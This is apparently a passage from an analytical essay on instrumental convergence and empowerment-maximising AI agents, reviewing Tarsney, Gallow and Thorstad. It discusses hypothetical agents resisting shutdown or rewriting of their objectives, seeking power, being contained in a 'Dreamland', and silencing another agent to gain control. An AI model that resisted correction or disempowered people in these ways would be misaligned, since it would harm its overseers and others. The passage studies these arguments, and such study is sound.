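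These cases come from worlds designed to separate the measures. In 50,000 randomly generated states, empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497. Within a group of 50 states, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation 57.8 per cent of the time. Even this figure may overstate the usual agreement between the measures, because every outcome in the simulation was somebody's possible goal, so there were no useless switches.

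Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss a robot that assists a person, but the inequalities would also apply to an artificial agent with a set of possible goals. An agent that can attain many different goals must have substantial empowerment, but an agent with high empowerment may control only the equivalent of the switchboard. This fits the ant that earned high scores through tiny changes in posture. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence that an agent could do anything useful or harmful to people.

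### Can options be ranked by power?

Turner's theorem assumes a particular kind of reward and world. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses a more general setting, in which an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. Each plan gives a probability distribution over outcomes, called a lottery. The agent maximises expected utility. We have no more reason to think it prefers one outcome to another than the reverse, can't rule out any set of preferences, and assume only that it isn't indifferent to everything.

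Tarsney defines power as access to a wider range of lotteries. "Wider" can mean several things, and the strength of the forecast depends on which is meant. The table shows how such an agent would choose between options A and B.

| How A compares with B | The agent's choice |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B does, and more | A is more likely |
| A extends B's range in every direction | A, with probability 1 |
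| A offers more than B after relabelling the outcomes | A is at least as likely |
| A extends B's range in every direction after relabelling | A is more likely, but not certain |

Survival usually falls into the first row, since a living agent could in principle do nothing and get the same lottery as a dead one. An all-purpose resource such as money may come close to the second row, because it can help with almost anything. Tarsney admits that both examples are somewhat idealised. Real choices usually close off some possibilities while opening others, in which case perhaps none of the four comparisons applies.

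Tarsney proves that no definition of power can fill this gap completely. Suppose there are four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three of the outcomes equally and dislikes the fourth is certain to get one it likes with the first option, but has only a 5/6 chance with the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it with the first option and a 1/2 chance with the second. The better option depends on how many outcomes the agent likes, so ranking the options by power can't predict its choice without more information about its goals.

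This limit doesn't apply to an agent whose goal is empowerment, since its score is a number and any two numbers can be compared. Ruling out one of the four outcomes gives 0.42 bits and favouring one gives 0.21, so the agent takes the first option. Under independent uniform utilities, both options have an expected value of exactly 0.6, so an average over possible goals favours neither. This difference makes the empowerment agent's choice easier to predict, but also a poor guide to what agents with other goals will do.

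Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence is most informative for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which would let them bring about any outcome with certainty or near certainty. Almost every agent would want this power, and many would take large risks to get it. We can predict much less from instrumental convergence in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power requires sacrifices and nobody can get close to absolute power.

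Absolute power over N outcomes would also give an agent the highest possible empowerment, log₂ N bits. But those outcomes are only the sensor readings its designer chose to count. An agent with a delusion box, which lets it set its own sensor readings, could therefore have absolute power in this sense and no reason to take over anything outside the box. This does not establish whether the same agent would be harmless with a different sensor.

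### Weak biases and Russian roulette

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the instrumental argument under less favourable assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. These can include desires about how an outcome comes about as well as about the outcome itself. With desires sampled this way, Sia is equally likely to prefer either action in a single choice between two, even if one would bring more resources.

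Gallow does find some biases, including one towards actions that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an action with many possible results is an average of good and bad ones, so it tends to be middling, while an action with only one possible result is more often the very best or the very worst. In one illustration with three actions, the probabilities of choosing them are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. This is not a strong drive, and gaining new abilities may make the future less certain.

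Sia is also biased towards keeping its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain to take the first prize. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three possible outcomes, so if each outcome is equally likely to be the best, Sia will keep its desires two times in three.

This bias need not carry over to an agent that maximises empowerment. Ordinary empowerment measures what the agent could do from a state, regardless of the program it will be running there. Rewriting the agent's objective without changing its body or surroundings wouldn't change the score, so a greedy agent would have no reason to resist. An agent that maximised the total of its future scores might resist, because its rewritten successor might enter states with little empowerment.

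Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that allow more choices later, which matches the fork example. But the agent must make these choices itself. If chance picked the final state on the right-hand path, Sia would be equally likely to go either way. Similarly, empowerment doesn't increase with variety that the agent doesn't control.

A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk death, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. In each round, Sia can choose a safe option that ends the game or a one-in-six risk of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Sia will probably play if it settles on a complete plan at the start, because most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette.

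A greedy empowered agent would play too, if the safe option left it alive with nothing to choose. The safe state would then score 0. A survivor of the first round has two distinguishable options, or 1 bit, so the expected score for playing is 0.83 bits. After ten rounds, the agent would have only about a 16 per cent chance of being alive. If the safe option led instead to an open floor with 5.93 bits, the agent would take it immediately. The forecast that empowered agents avoid death therefore holds only when staying alive leaves them enough options.

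### From useful to pursued

An agent may not pursue power even when power would be useful to it. Gallow gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many projects, but few people attempt it because of the time it would take. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) builds on this distinction by separating three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that power would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goals, the second is that the agent is likely to pursue power, and the third is that many agents would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for AI catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad points out that money would serve many of a person's goals, but most people don't rob banks, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law.

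It is much easier to argue that an agent will pursue power when power is its objective than when power is only useful for other goals. A program that always takes the action with the most empowerment has no moral constraints or other goals to weigh against it. Other goals matter again if a designer adds empowerment to a task reward or uses it only to break ties, as "everything else being equal" suggests. A greedy agent may also fail to pursue power that lies beyond its horizon.

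How much power an empowerment-maximising agent would seek remains an open question. Empowerment has a ceiling when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as in the closed room. Each added outcome also increases it by less than the one before. Going from one outcome to two adds 1 bit, while going from 1,000 to 1,001 adds about 0.0014 bits. These diminishing gains would matter if the agent had other goals to weigh against them, but a pure maximiser would still take the extra outcome unless it had reached the ceiling.

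Thorstad's more direct objection to Turner's theorem is that showing an agent would resist shutdown doesn't show that it would try to disempower anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with long horizons will accumulate resources to the detriment of others. In Crafter, the empowered agent's resource gathering depended on counting the inventory as the outcome, a design choice that doesn't follow from the theorem.

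Another objection is that shuffled versions of a reward function may not be equally likely. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffled version of these values would favour robbery, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have had it. Training may likewise make some values far more likely than others. This is a strong objection to using the theorem to forecast what trained agents will do. It doesn't affect the direct argument about empowerment, which depends on the objective as written and not on a count of alternatives.

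One of Thorstad's objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a sealed network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep. An agent can move freely among them but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the rest of the world has three final states, counting reward functions implies that 10 out of 13 favour Dreamland. Designers could then contain most agents by telling them about it. A sensible agent would presumably see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same, but then counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour.

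An empowerment-maximizing agent would choose Dreamland if its sensor can tell the ten states there apart, because they offer 3.32 bits, compared with 1.58 at the junction. The score doesn't depend on whether the states are useful. This choice, which Thorstad presents as an absurd consequence of the theorem, is a straightforward prediction for this agent. A designer might therefore be able to contain such an agent by giving it a Dreamland, but only if Dreamland offers more distinguishable outcomes than the outside world and the designer doesn't later change which outcomes the sensor can distinguish.

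### Whether one agent's power reduces another's

None of these proofs establishes dominance. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when agents that seek POWER will disempower others. Tarsney shows why we can't work this out from the definition of power alone. If friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they will accept any topping anyone suggests, each has absolute power over the pizza, and no one has taken it from anyone else. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one friend has the power to get a topping only if the others can't prevent it.

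The pizza example also shows how this would affect an empowered agent. If there are two possible toppings and its friend defers to it, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Suppose instead that the friend insists on a topping and a coin decides whose request the kitchen follows. The coin, like the tendon between the pendulums, makes one agent's control depend on what the other does. If the agent can't predict the friend's request, it gets the topping it asks for three-quarters of the time, and its empowerment falls to 0.19 bits. If it knows that the friend always asks for peppers, its empowerment is 0.32 bits. Silencing the friend would restore the full bit in either case, so the agent gains more by silencing a friend it can't predict.
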